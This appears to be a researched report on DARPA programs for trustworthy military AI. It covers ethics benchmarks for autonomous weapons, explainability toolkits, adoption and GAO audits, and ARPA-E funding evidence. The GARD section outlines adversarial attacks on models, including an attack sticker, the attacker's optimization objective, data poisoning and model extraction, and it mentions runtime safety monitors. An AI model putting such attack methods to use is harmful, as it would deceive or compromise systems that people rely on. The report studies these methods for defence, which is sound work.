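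DARPA modeled the program on technology readiness levels, a scale that NASA developed in the 1970s and that now runs from 1, for an observed basic principle, to 9, for a system proven in use. The agency's call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), suggests similar "autonomy readiness levels", under which a weapon might reach level 5 for responsibility and level 8 for equity. DARPA wanted a template for autonomous weapons, which it considered the most demanding case, and did not expect the teams to finish the scale.

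The comparison only partly fits. Engineers mostly agree on what it means for a sensor to work, and the scale records how far they have tested it. People disagree about what a weapon should do in a hard case, and more testing won't settle the disagreement.

DARPA took its ethical standards from five principles that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020:

| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Responsible | people use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI |
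| Equitable | organizations take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias |
| Traceable | staff understand the technology and can audit its methods and data |
| Reliable | the AI has well-defined uses, and testing covers its safety and effectiveness in them |
| Governable | the AI avoids unintended consequences, and people can shut it off |

Most of these principles concern people and organizations, so a simulated mission can reveal little about them. It can't show, for example, whether a developer took steps to reduce bias. The boundaries between the principles are also loose. DARPA's example of reliability is the ability to deactivate a misbehaving system, which falls under governability in the Pentagon's definitions.

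DARPA set targets for the benchmarks too. *Coverage* is the share of scenarios that a benchmark can assess correctly, with a goal of 80% in the first phase and 95% in the second. *Repeatability* is how often it returns the correct level when a scenario changes slightly, with goals of 68% and 95%. In DARPA's example, a benchmark that gives 30 of 50 similar scenarios the same score has 60% repeatability. By that calculation, a benchmark that gave every weapon the same grade would score 100%. *Compactness*, which is better when a benchmark needs fewer inputs, had no target yet. Someone has to decide which level is correct, and DARPA planned to have a group of advisers on ethics, law and society review the results from a human point of view.

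### How Kitware's benchmark works

*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) describes the most complete published method. The team comes from Kitware, the University of Pennsylvania, the simulation company Duality Robotics and several other organizations. The paper credits DARPA and uses ASIMOV's five principles and readiness levels, but it doesn't name ASIMOV.

The researchers broke the principles down into 43 attributes, 121 behaviors and 135 *observables*, which are facts that software can read from a simulation's log, such as whether a drone detected a certain vehicle. A test has four steps:

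1. A user describes the mission in ordinary words, and a language model converts the description into simulator settings.
2. Software generates up to tens of thousands of variations, for example by changing the weather, the GPS signal or the number of bystanders.
3. The drone's software flies the missions in a realistic simulation.
4. The benchmark marks each observable as a pass or a fail and combines the marks.

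Each observable also has a difficulty of up to 100, which depends on the conditions. The benchmark rates every condition separately and takes the lowest rating:

$$d = \min(d_{\text{rain}},\, d_{\text{fog}},\, d_{\text{altitude}},\, \ldots)$$

If light rain rates 20, fog 30 and the drone's altitude 50, the difficulty is 20, the lowest of the three. This is a cautious way to treat a success, since the drone has handled at least that much. It works less well for failures, because if a drone fails in thick fog on a dry day, the low rain rating makes the test look easy.

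Rain and fog make a target hard to see, which is different from making a decision ethically hard. DARPA had said it wanted to measure how weapons reason about ethical situations, not how well they detect objects. The researchers' own experiment came closer to that goal by varying the number of civilians present and how near they were.

In that experiment, a small drone searched for targets such as a mobile radar, in 215 configurations with 12 levels of difficulty. It classified objects well and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets near civilians, even at low difficulty, and Diller and colleagues concluded that it should not be deployed where bystanders are likely. Measuring only mission success would have missed this. The failure is not very surprising, since none of the conditions the researchers list for engaging a target concerns bystanders. They tested only one drone,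 so it is still unknown whether the benchmark can rank different weapons.

### A strike beside a hospital

Suppose a drone finds what may be a mobile radar on a truck parked beside a hospital. The evaluators check three observables, with invented difficulties of 30, 50 and 70. By REBAR's rules, the score for a run is the lowest difficulty among the observables that the drone passed, and the confidence is the share that it passed. (The benchmark also gives a few points of partial credit, which this example leaves out.)

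| Run | Identifies the truck (30) | Recognizes the hospital (50) | Does not mark the truck for attack (70) | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | pass | pass | 30 | 100% |
| 2 | fail | pass | pass | 50 | 67% |
| 3 | pass | pass | fail | 30 | 67% |

The drone did worse in run 2 than in run 1 but got a higher score, because the task it failed was the easiest and no longer counted toward the minimum. Diller and colleagues acknowledge this effect in their own example and rely on the confidence figure to reveal the failure. But runs 2 and 3 have the same confidence, although marking a target beside a hospital is a much worse mistake than failing to identify a truck. An evaluator would have to look at the individual observables, as the researchers did when they found the problem with bystanders.

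Evaluators can score much of this scenario fairly. The simulator records what the truck really is, so they can check whether the drone identified it correctly. If the drone reports 80% confidence that the truck is a radar in 1,000 such cases, about 800 of the trucks should be radars. Evaluators can also check whether the drone estimated the blast radius correctly and stopped when ordered to.

The third observable requires judgment. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the truck is a radar, and a strike would probably kill two patients whether it is a radar or an ambulance. Someone has to decide whether 80% is certain enough and whether destroying a radar would justify two deaths. Once a person has set a rule for such decisions, the benchmark can measure how well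 the drone follows it, but not whether the rule is right.

Even setting the pass marks involves such decisions. In one of REBAR's examples, a drone passes if it detects a vehicle in half of the camera frames with a confidence of at least 0.35. That standard may be reasonable for a search, but using it for a strike would be reckless.

### Choosing the tests and the weights

Realistic simulations are expensive, so evaluators can't run every scenario. Saab and MIT are developing a system for ASIMOV in which a language model helps alter scenarios to bring out ethical problems. Parashar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEED-SET*, a DARPA-funded paper from MIT and Saab, give a method for choosing the next test. One statistical model predicts a scenario's measurable outcomes, such as damage or cost. A second model learns how somebody judges those outcomes, by asking which of two they prefer. The method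 then runs the scenarios with the highest value of

$$V(x) = I_{\text{outcomes}}(x) + \mathbb{E}\big[I_{\text{judgment}}(x) + h(x)\big]$$

The two $I$ terms measure how much the two models would learn from scenario $x$, and $h(x)$ measures how well the scenario's predicted outcome fits what the judge is looking for.

In one experiment, a firefighting drone had to decide whether to spray retardant, and the judge looked for scenarios with heavy chemical damage and a high risk that the fire would spread. In another, on an electrical grid, one imaginary stakeholder cared about underserved areas and the other about cost. The best scenario for the stakeholder concerned with underserved areas was expensive, while the best one for the stakeholder concerned with cost neglected those areas. The method produced up to twice as many good test cases as the methods it was compared with. However, the judge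 in these experiments was the language model GPT-4o, working from a written criterion, and the researchers measured success with a formula they had written to match that criterion. They showed that the method can find scenarios that fit a given criterion, but they did not test it on weapons, and they take no position on which ethical criteria are correct.

The UNSW team works with Arizona State University on a project called "Adversarial Generative Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems" (ASU News, *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness*). In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, a UNSW paper with Defense Department funding, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) tried to combine ethical measures without asking a person to weight them. They rated a weapon in two kinds of situation on *force protection*,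 which represents the military advantage of a strike, and on *proportionality*. A higher total means a better case for using the weapon in that situation.

| | Force protection | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 15 | 4 |
| Scenario 2 | 8 | 10 |

If force protection has weight $w$, the totals are

$$S_1 = 15w + 4(1-w) \qquad S_2 = 8w + 10(1-w)$$

Scenario 1 ranks above Scenario 2 whenever $w$ is above 6/13, or about 0.46. The researchers' three methods gave weights of 0.54, 0.50 and 0.07, so Scenario 1 ranks higher under the first two methods and Scenario 2 ranks higher under the third.

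All three methods derive the weights from how much the ratings vary in simulation. Akay and colleagues reason that if casualties are high in every scenario, they should count for less. This makes sense for ranking the scenarios, because a factor that is the same in all of them can't change their order, but it doesn't justify ignoring casualties when deciding whether to use the weapon at all. The third method also uses an expert's estimates, but it gives the most weight to the attribute on which the expert and the simulation disagree most, which may not be the one the expert considers most important.

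CoVar wants to represent the scenario and the commander's intent as a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts such as "truck next to hospital". According to Space Daily, its system, GEARS, will use these graphs to rate how ethically challenging a scenario is. CoVar's chief technology officer, Pete Torrione, called this "a new mathematics of ethics" in Military Embedded Systems.

### What the program has published

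In its call, DARPA expected to require teams to get permission before publishing. By December 2024, it was promising that the work would be public and the tools open to everyone. Two years later, the public results appear to consist mainly of papers like the three above, none of which mentions ASIMOV. DARPA has not published a comparison of the seven teams' benchmarks, their coverage and repeatability scores, or an agreed set of readiness levels. Its program page, *ASIMOV*, lists only aims.

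The 24 months would have ended around the end of 2026. DARPA does not seem to have announced whether it went ahead with the second phase. Two of the papers came out in 2026, but they may describe work from the first phase.

### Arguments over a common score

The program manager, T. J. Klausutis, admitted at the start that "we don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". The case for trying is that the military will buy autonomous weapons anyway, and its testers need some way to compare them. With a common test, developers also have to specify in advance what counts as a failure. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and visiting scholar at DARPA, told The New Republic that it would be useful to show more definitively whether a computer can capture ethics. That is a good argument for the program, provided DARPA publishes the result even if it is negative.

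The philosopher Peter Asaro objected in the same article that ethics "isn't quantitative", and that people develop moral character by making poor decisions and learning from them. His objection applies better to building a moral machine than to testing a weapon. A driving test keeps some dangerous drivers off the road without measuring their character. The UNSW example raises a harder problem, because the ranking of its two scenarios depends on how one weighs military advantage against proportionality. DARPA partly avoided this by accepting a separate score for each principle, but someone eventually has to combine the scores because the decision to field a weapon is yes or no.

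A score could also be treated as permission to use a weapon. DARPA wrote that standards would be critical to "wider acceptance of autonomy", so making these weapons easier to accept was part of the purpose. A commander might attack a city with a weapon that had passed in open country, and blame the score if civilians died. REBAR's result shows that a score can instead be a reason to keep a weapon out of such places, but somebody must have the authority to enforce that restriction.

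The scores are based on the military's own values, and DARPA made the commander's intent central to them. REBAR also lets users adjust the tables that define difficulty to suit new missions. But two buyers could then give the same weapon different grades, and its seller would prefer the easier table. Lockheed Martin and RTX, which both make weapons, were among the companies DARPA paid to design the tests. DARPA planned to have government evaluators check the results, which is a real safeguard, but the ethics group could only advise.

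### Is there still a customer?

Pentagon policy has changed since DARPA chose its five principles. On January 9, 2026, the department issued three memoranda setting out an "AI-first" agenda, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The new AI strategy's section on responsible AI promises "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" (Defense One, 2026). The strategy rules out models with "ideological 'tuning'" and requires contracts for AI services to allow "any lawful use".

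In February, the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's limits barring it from using the company's products for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of US citizens. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) cites this as a sign that the department was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards.

The main policy on such weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires commanders and operators to use autonomous weapons with care and in accordance with the law of war, but does not ban them. On June 5, 2026, presidential memorandum NSPM-11 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. In July, Just Security still described the update as pending. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the directive should also cover software that picks targets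 for a whole force of drones. A benchmark for such software would have to evaluate how it divides targets among many weapons, which is much harder than testing one drone.

Much of what ASIMOV measures is probably still useful to the Pentagon. "Any lawful use" still requires weapons to comply with the law, and a weapon that can't tell civilians from soldiers may break it. NSPM-11 also requires that people be able to monitor and correct AI systems, which is close to what the Pentagon meant by "governable". The need for testing is also growing. According to CSIS, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had a budget of $225 million when the Pentagon set it up in late 2025, and the request for fiscal year 2027 was about $54 billion. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026)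 reported new deadlines for it in December.

These buyers may want the tests without the ethical label. It looks especially hard to persuade a department that has turned against diversity policies to accept the equity principle, even though that principle is about unintended bias in AI, which can also make a weapon less accurate. Some legislators want to preserve the original standards. S. 4697, a bill before the U.S. Congress, refers to the five principles as they stood on January 1, 2025, presumably so the department could not weaken them by rewriting them.

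## Which results were adopted, and by whom?

Other researchers adopted ideas from DARPA's trust programs, and the Pentagon's AI office adopted some of the programs' software for testing models. None of the programs seems to have put a system into service with the analysts, operators and medics DARPA had in mind.

"Adoption" can mean at least four things: other researchers cite a paper or build on it, people outside the project use the software, a military test office makes a method part of its testing, or a unit uses a system in its daily work. Citing a paper takes only an interested reader, but keeping a system in service takes a budget, training, maintenance and someone willing to answer for its mistakes. One kind of adoption is therefore weak evidence of the others.

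### XAITK, the program's toolkit

Researchers still draw on the Explainable AI program's papers. They have extended network dissection to newer kinds of model, and reviews published in 2025 present RISE, the method that hides parts of an image, as a current technique.

The program's main software legacy is the Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK). Kitware says it took part in the program from 2017 and built the first version of the toolkit in a one-year follow-on project. According to the XAITK website, the toolkit consists of a searchable collection of separate contributions and a common software framework. The collection covers both of the program's challenge areas, analytics and autonomy.

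*Xaitk-Saliency*, by Hu, Tunison and colleagues, describes the framework's package for making saliency maps. The package handles image classification, image similarity, object detection and reinforcement learning, and its methods include RISE. Because the methods share an interface, a developer can run several on the same model and compare the maps, which the program itself never did. However, the toolkit can't show which map helps a user most.

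Kitware was soon discussing the package with the Joint AI Center, then the Pentagon's AI office. That office's successor, the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), made XAITK part of its Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a set of tools for testing AI models across the Defense Department. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* (2024) explains that the department's testing was fragmented because different programs built tools that might not work together. JATIC's tools therefore follow shared rules for how software represents things like an object detector and its output. According to XAITK's *JATIC* documentation, the developers considered rewriting their object detection interface to fit these rules or adding a wrapper to translate between the two.

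The Pentagon also paid Kitware for upkeep, through a $1.7 million contract for testing software and then a one-year award of $2.2 million in November 2024. The second award also covered the Natural Robustness Toolkit, which simulates conditions that can degrade an image (Kitware, 2024). Kitware wanted to combine this toolkit with saliency maps, so that when blur made a detector fail, for example, a map might show what the detector had responded to instead.

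XAITK is thus in use and has at least entered a military test suite, but it is less clear whether it has changed the outcome of any test. In late 2024, Kitware still described moving the tools into "more operational environments" as a goal. The company continues to offer XAITK in its *AI Test, Evaluation, and Assurance*, but there seems to be no public account from 2025 or 2026 of testers rejecting or repairing a military model because of one of XAITK's maps.

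The toolkit's users also differ from the ones DARPA planned for. DARPA had wanted to help an analyst decide whether to pursue an alert, but the XAITK developers wrote the saliency package for data scientists and other developers.

### LIME and SHAP came from elsewhere

LIME and SHAP are probably the explanation tools that practitioners use most, and neither came from the program. LIME came from the University of Washington in 2016, before the program's teams started work. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, also at the University of Washington, released SHAP in May 2017, the month the program began. Their funding came mainly from the National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health and the American Cancer Society.

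SHAP takes the difference between a model's prediction for one case and its average prediction, and divides that difference among the inputs by a rule from game theory:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i$$

Here $f(x)$ is the prediction, $\phi_0$ is the average prediction, and $\phi_i$ is the contribution assigned to input $i$. Suppose a bank's model estimates the average applicant's risk of default at 10% and one applicant's at 25%. SHAP might add 9 percentage points for a low income and 8 for existing debts, and subtract 2 for a long employment record.

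LIME and SHAP suit a bank or an insurer, whose data are mostly tables with named columns. DARPA's teams worked mainly on images, video and game-playing agents, so they were not really competing for the same users. LIME and SHAP also work with a model the user already has, while several of DARPA's teams built explanations into new models that a customer would also have had to adopt.

### In the Moment: papers, code and a new subject

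Kitware and its university partners report 60 publications from In the Moment, the program on matching a chosen person's decisions. Nine were at the 2025 meeting of ACL, a leading conference on language processing, and five were at that year's ICML, a leading conference on machine learning. The program's own researchers wrote these publications, so the count doesn't show how much other people have used the work.

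Anyone can use the software, but there is little sign of outside users. In November 2024, Kitware's two public code repositories for the program had a total of two "stars" (public bookmarks) and five copies. These numbers are old, and people can download the code without changing these counts. The best evidence of adoption is Dstl's trial with British medics, though Dstl adopted only a research procedure and did not approve an AI for use.

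DARPA also changed the program's second phase, which it had planned to be about mass-casualty triage, by adding cybersecurity when the phase began in April 2025. It came closest to explaining the change publicly later that year, when it told small companies that it had "just added cyber defense" and was "exploring generality more systematically". Adding a second area fits the program's original ambition. When Kitware announced its contract, it wrote that other areas would follow if triage succeeded.

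DARPA did not abandon triage, since the trials with medics continued and its *SBIR* call of August 2025 still used triage as the main example. The fate of the mass-casualty plan is less clear. DARPA has been running a separate three-year prize competition on mass-casualty triage, the Triage Challenge, whose second year ended in October 2025 (DARPA, 2025). The overlap might have made a second effort less attractive, but DARPA does not seem to have given that as a reason.

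The cybersecurity work is still in simulation. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, started with a software agent that had learned to defend a simulated network by reinforcement learning. Its training gave it no reason to protect three critical servers. The researchers wanted it to protect them according to an operator's priority: confidentiality, integrity (keeping data unaltered) or availability. They blended its choices with those of a second policy that favors the priority:

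$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{trained}}(a) + \alpha\,\pi_{\text{aligned}}(a)$$

Here $\pi(a)$ is the probability of taking action $a$, and $\alpha$ sets how much the priority counts. In the *switching* version, $\alpha$ is 1 when an attacker has compromised a relevant server and 0 the rest of the time, so the agent always reacts one step late. The researchers compared these versions with an agent retrained to earn a bonus for protecting the servers. The results for confidentiality on a network of 16 machines were as follows:

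| Defender | Actions that fit the priority | Score on the rest of the network (0 is best) | Damage to critical servers (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only monitors | 0% | −3,199 | 0.61 |
| Original agent | 0% | −588 | 0.61 |
| Always follows the priority | 100% | −3,648 | 0.27 |
| Switches | 52% | −970 | 0.28 |
| Retrained with a large bonus | 90% | −723 | 0.27 |

The agent that always followed the priority did worse on the rest of the network than one that took no defensive action. It protected the critical servers barely better than the switching agent, although its alignment score was nearly twice as high. The share of aligned actions is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent protects what the operator cares about.

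Retraining gave the best balance on this small network, but it has to be repeated whenever priorities change, and it worked badly on larger networks. With 46 machines and availability as the priority, only 6% of the retrained agent's actions fit the priority, compared with 51% for the switching agent. But the switching agent's penalty on the rest of the network was more than five times the original agent's.

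The move from triage to cyber defense also changed what the program measured. The target in triage was a person's pattern of choices, while in cyber defense it was the highest possible score on an objective the operator selects. No human defenders took part, so the experiment can't show whether people would delegate more readily to a cyber agent that decides as they do. In January 2026, Kitware still described deployment in any field as a future possibility.

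### Three programs that did not rely on explanations

DARPA also funded other programs meant to justify trust in AI. Three overlapped with Explainable AI, and each gave a different kind of evidence that a system would work.

**Assured Autonomy** developed safety arguments for systems that learn. Engineers often justify a safety-critical system with an *assurance case*, which breaks a claim such as "the aircraft will stay on the taxiway" into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. If the aircraft relies on a neural network, this evidence may no longer apply in conditions unlike the network's training data. The program's teams therefore used monitors during operation as well as mathematical checks and testing beforehand.

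In one test case, from Boeing, a neural network helped an aircraft taxi by using camera images to estimate its distance from the center line. If a monitor detects an unfamiliar image, or detects that the aircraft is drifting toward the edge, a simpler backup controller can take over or stop the aircraft. The safety argument then relies on the monitor and the backup controller, which are easier to check than the network, but it holds only if the monitor detects problems in time.

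Competency-Aware Machine Learning, which DARPA announced in 2019, aimed to build systems that could report their own limits. BAE Systems, for example, worked on software that compared present conditions with a system's past experience. A ground robot that had crossed dry terrain hundreds of times but mud only twice could warn its operator before crossing a muddy field. This would answer two of Explainable AI's questions, when a system succeeds and when it fails, without explaining any single decision. But the robot might still miss a kind of danger it has no category for.

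**Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)** built defenses against people who deliberately fool AI systems. In CSIS's interview, Turek gave the example of a specially designed sticker that makes a model mistake a tank for a school bus. In the usual formulation, the attacker looks for the small change that does the most harm:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

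Here $x$ is the image, $\delta$ is the attacker's change, $\varepsilon$ limits its size, $y$ is the correct label, and $L$ measures how wrong the model $f$ is. A defense tuned to one attack often fails against others, so DARPA wanted defenses that worked against broad categories of attack, and better ways to test them.

DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception* page lists public tools from Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research. Armory, a testbed, runs a defense against known attacks in realistic scenarios, which the tester can alter. It uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a software library that covers four threats: altering a model's inputs, poisoning its training data, copying the model, and extracting information about the training data. The researchers also released a dataset of images with adversarial patches, and training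 materials for developers.

GARD has the clearest handover of the three. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) quotes Turek as saying that DARPA had provided some of the tools to the CDAO, which could adapt them to military needs. The program was ending by then, and the Pentagon had requested $10 million for it in fiscal year 2024 and nothing in 2025. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, also lists the tools as resources, which shows interest but doesn't establish that anyone there uses them.

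Assured Autonomy and Competency-Aware Machine Learning produced papers and research software. Verification researchers have continued to use the taxiing network as a test problem, but neither program appears to have a publicly documented military customer.

### Testers adopted more than operators

| Program | Papers | Software | Military testing | In service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI | still in use in 2025 | XAITK | part of the CDAO's test suite | no public example |
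| In the Moment | about 60 publications | open, with few visible users | British trial of the method, 2025 | no public example |
| GARD | many, in a crowded field | ART and Armory | CDAO received tools | no public example |
| Assured Autonomy | taxiing network still a test problem | research tools | no clear example | no public example |
| Competency-Aware Machine Learning | research on self-assessment | research tools | no clear example | no public example |

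ASIMOV, whose public results by late 2026 were a few scattered papers, is too recent to judge in the same way.

Tools for testers have been adopted more often than tools for operators, though the evidence comes from very few programs and mostly from one customer, the CDAO. The CDAO was an unusually easy customer to find because its job includes supplying shared tools to the whole department. Turek called it a "natural transition partner". An operator's tool, by contrast, has to fit into a particular weapon or intelligence system, whose managers have their own budgets and schedules.

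Testers can also tolerate a less reliable tool than operators can. A tester who gets a false lead from a saliency map can check it with another method and loses only an afternoon. An operator may have seconds to decide, and experiments have not reliably shown that explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes, so the operators' reluctance may be sensible.

Selling to testers is also risky, because testers depend on the Defense Department's willingness to pay for scrutiny. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E, the department's operational testing office, to cut its staff roughly in half.

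### What the auditors found

In *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how DARPA's results reach users. DARPA had successfully completed 150 programs between fiscal years 2010 and 2014. GAO could not reliably report how many had passed their results to users, because DARPA defined and recorded these transitions inconsistently.

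The auditors instead studied a random sample of ten programs and found four factors behind successful transitions:

- military or commercial demand for the technology
- a link to a research area in which DARPA had a lasting interest
- active collaboration with likely users
- clearly defined technical goals that the program achieved

GAO considered demand and DARPA's lasting interest the most important factors in adoption, and both were generally evident when a program started. Defense One's *GAO* (2015) cites RadioMap, a program to help the military use the radio spectrum more efficiently, as an example. The Defense Department already had that goal, and the Marine Corps was helping test the system.

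Ten programs are enough to suggest which factors matter but too few to measure their effects. If five of the ten had reached users, the true share among all 150 could plausibly have been anywhere from about 20% to 80%. Hindsight also makes the factors look more obvious, since a program that found a customer will seem to have had demand all along.

The Explainable AI program shows that demand for research can develop after the work begins. When DARPA issued its call for proposals in 2016, the Pentagon had no central AI office to adopt the results. The Joint AI Center opened in 2018, and its successor became the toolkit's main customer. Strictly requiring evidence of demand at the start might have counted against the program.

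GAO also found that DARPA treated transition as a secondary priority. Program managers were responsible for it but got little training, and the agency's regular reviews did not consistently examine their plans. GAO recommended that DARPA assess these plans regularly, improve the training and share more technical data from finished programs. The Defense Department did not agree to carry out any of the recommendations as proposed, arguing that DARPA already discussed transition throughout a program and tailored its training to each one. By 2018 DARPA had moved its transition staff directly under the director. GAO closed all three recommendations as "not implemented", and it does not seem to have repeated the audit.

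A handover also does not show whether a result was used afterward. In 2013, GAO reviewed the Pentagon's own transition programs, which reported that, on average, over 70% of their projects had reached a user. About a quarter of the projects had gone to organizations such as test centers for further development, and most of the programs did not track projects after the handover. If a handover counts as success, XAITK and GARD's tools both succeeded, whether or not anyone in the department uses them today.

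### How much credit does DARPA deserve?

Explainable AI became a large field during DARPA's program, but it would have grown anyway. Deep learning was spreading into medicine, lending and policing, and European data protection law gave companies another reason to explain automated decisions. Researchers working on a military training simulation had already used the term "explainable artificial intelligence" in 2004, before the program began.

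Counting papers before and after the program would credit DARPA with all of this growth. A better estimate compares the topics DARPA funded with similar ones it didn't:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{funded}_{\text{after}} - \text{funded}_{\text{before}}) - (\text{unfunded}_{\text{after}} - \text{unfunded}_{\text{before}})$$

If papers on the funded topics rose from 100 to 500 a year and papers on unfunded topics rose from 100 to 400, DARPA could claim credit for 100 of the 400 extra papers a year. That estimate could be too high, because DARPA's managers look for topics that are about to take off, or too low, because the program also drew attention to the whole field, including the unfunded topics.

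Funding acknowledgments don't reliably show which results came from DARPA's programs. The LIME paper acknowledges a research center that DARPA helped sponsor, so anyone searching for the agency's name would count LIME as a DARPA result, even though the Explainable AI program had nothing to do with it. Network dissection is harder to classify because DARPA funded its development but not its invention.

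The same difficulty applies to GARD's most widely known tool, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which DARPA (2021) acknowledged originated outside the program. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* reports that IBM built it and quotes program manager Bruce Draper as claiming only that GARD "made it better".

DARPA has the strongest claim to credit for work that few others had a reason to fund. Companies and universities were already producing saliency maps, but researchers gain little prestige from maintaining a shared toolkit, and companies gain little from giving one away. Similarly, it is hard to see who else would have paid for In the Moment's research on whether combat medics prefer an AI that shares their priorities.

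## What is mission-driven, time-limited funding good and bad at?

DARPA-style funding works best when people can agree beforehand what would count as success and can reach it in a few years. This suits some parts of alignment research, such as testing whether an explanation is faithful, but it poorly suits finding out whether a capable AI has aims of its own. The evidence on the DARPA model comes mostly from microelectronics and energy, so it gives only limited guidance on AI.

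### When the DARPA model suits a problem

*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney, 2019) concludes that mission-driven, time-limited funding suits research with a practical mission, on a young technology, in a field where ideas, people and money have trouble finding one another. A young technology is one near the bottom of an S-curve, the typical path on which performance improves slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all. *ARPA* (Fuchs, 2019), a set of slides that draws on the same work, contrasts DARPA with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which funds biomedical scientists. DARPA starts from a mission and gives its staff power over the projects, while the institute lets scientists choose their own problems and pursue them freely.

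Alignment research seems to qualify because it is young and scattered, but it lacks the agreed measure of performance that an S-curve needs. Nobody has a number for how well an AI's aims match those of its developers that is comparable to the measures used for batteries. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) describes a program on electric car batteries started in 2010 by ARPA-E, the US energy agency modeled on DARPA. Its targets were battery systems that stored more than 200 watt-hours per kilogram and cost no more than $250 per kilowatt-hour, when a typical system cost $800 to $1,200.

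Fuchs has also studied what DARPA's managers do besides handing out money. *Rethinking the role of the state in technology development* (2010) examines the agency's Microsystems Technology Office from 1992 to 2008. Fuchs argues that program managers kept up their informal practices throughout, and that observers who thought DARPA had effectively died under its director Tony Tether had looked at the agency's structure and culture and missed these practices. *A Role for the State in Influencing the Technological Frontier* (2015) describes the managers as rearranging the social networks among researchers to find and influence new directions. A manager in this role is a broker who hears about related work in groups that don't know each other and brings them together around a common theme.

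This account draws on archives, direct observation and oral histories, and it explains well how a manager can matter. It can't show how much difference brokering makes, because it covers one office and has no comparison group.

### What the energy agency's numbers show

ARPA-E's program directors choose projects themselves, as DARPA's managers do, but they also collect outside reviews of every full proposal. Researchers can therefore compare the directors' choices with those peer review would have produced. Goldstein and Kearney examined 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, of which the agency selected 31%. They ranked each program's proposals by average review score and set a cutoff at the number of projects the program funded. The battery program, for example, funded nine of 74 proposals, so its cutoff fell just below the ninth-highest score.

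Of 165 completed projects, 55% had review scores below the cutoff. That share would have been about 69% if the directors had ignored the reviews entirely, so they paid some attention to the scores but often overruled them.

The directors also liked proposals that divided the reviewers, and a bad review did little harm if another reviewer was enthusiastic. Among proposals with the same average score, a standard deviation one point higher went with a 14-percentage-point higher chance of selection. Scores of 2, 3 and 4, for example, have a standard deviation one point higher than three 3s.

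Projects from below the line did about as well as the others on publications, patents and commercial interest. This is some evidence that the directors judged well, but it is limited because Goldstein and Kearney could not observe what the rejected proposals would have achieved, and their data cover only the first few years of each project. The paper also discloses that Kearney works for an investment firm that supports some ARPA-E companies.

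Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues (2020), in *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E*, looked at what happened to companies. They compared 25 startups that the agency funded in 2010 with the rest of a set of 1,287 young clean-technology firms. Their statistical model allowed for each firm's age, technology, earlier patents and earlier investment, and gave an ARPA-E award a coefficient of about 0.7. In a model of this type, that means

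$$\frac{\text{patents per firm with an award}}{\text{patents per similar firm without one}} = e^{0.7} \approx 2$$

with a plausible range of 1.5 to 3.2. Promising applicants that ARPA-E had turned down patented no more than other firms did.

ARPA-E awardees had no detectable business advantage in the study. They may have raised between 0.7 and 5.1 times as much venture capital as similar firms, and they were not measurably more likely to survive or be acquired. An ARPA-E spokesperson objected in Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone* that the study excluded startups that came from university research the agency had sponsored.

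In an earlier comparison, reported in ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2018), ARPA-E projects were five times as likely to yield both a patent and a scientific paper as projects from the Energy Department's other research programs. But those programs fund different kinds of work, some of it basic science that nobody expects to patent.

None of these studies proves that this funding model causes better research. The agency chose its startups, so it may be good at spotting firms that were going to patent a lot anyway, and Goldstein and colleagues say they cannot separate the two explanations. The studies also can't show whether the deadline itself helps or hurts, because every ARPA-E project has a mission, a powerful director and a term of a few years. Patents are a fair sign of progress in batteries but would be a worse one in alignment, where a very useful result might be a proof that a popular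 method fails.

### The argument for deadlines and managers

The case for funding alignment research in this way rests on four premises:

1. A deadline and a named user force researchers to make claims that somebody can test.
2. One manager can join fields that don't normally meet.
3. An outside evaluator checks the results.
4. The manager can stop weak lines of research and move the money.

If all four hold, such a program should produce more usable knowledge than the same money spent on ordinary grants, which usually have no named user or outside evaluator.

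DARPA's teams did make testable claims. For example, evaluators in the In the Moment program measured the link between shared values and trust and found that it was small. Academic researchers could easily have asserted that link for years without measuring it. But a testable claim can still concern the wrong thing, and a program with a user tends to test what the user will notice.

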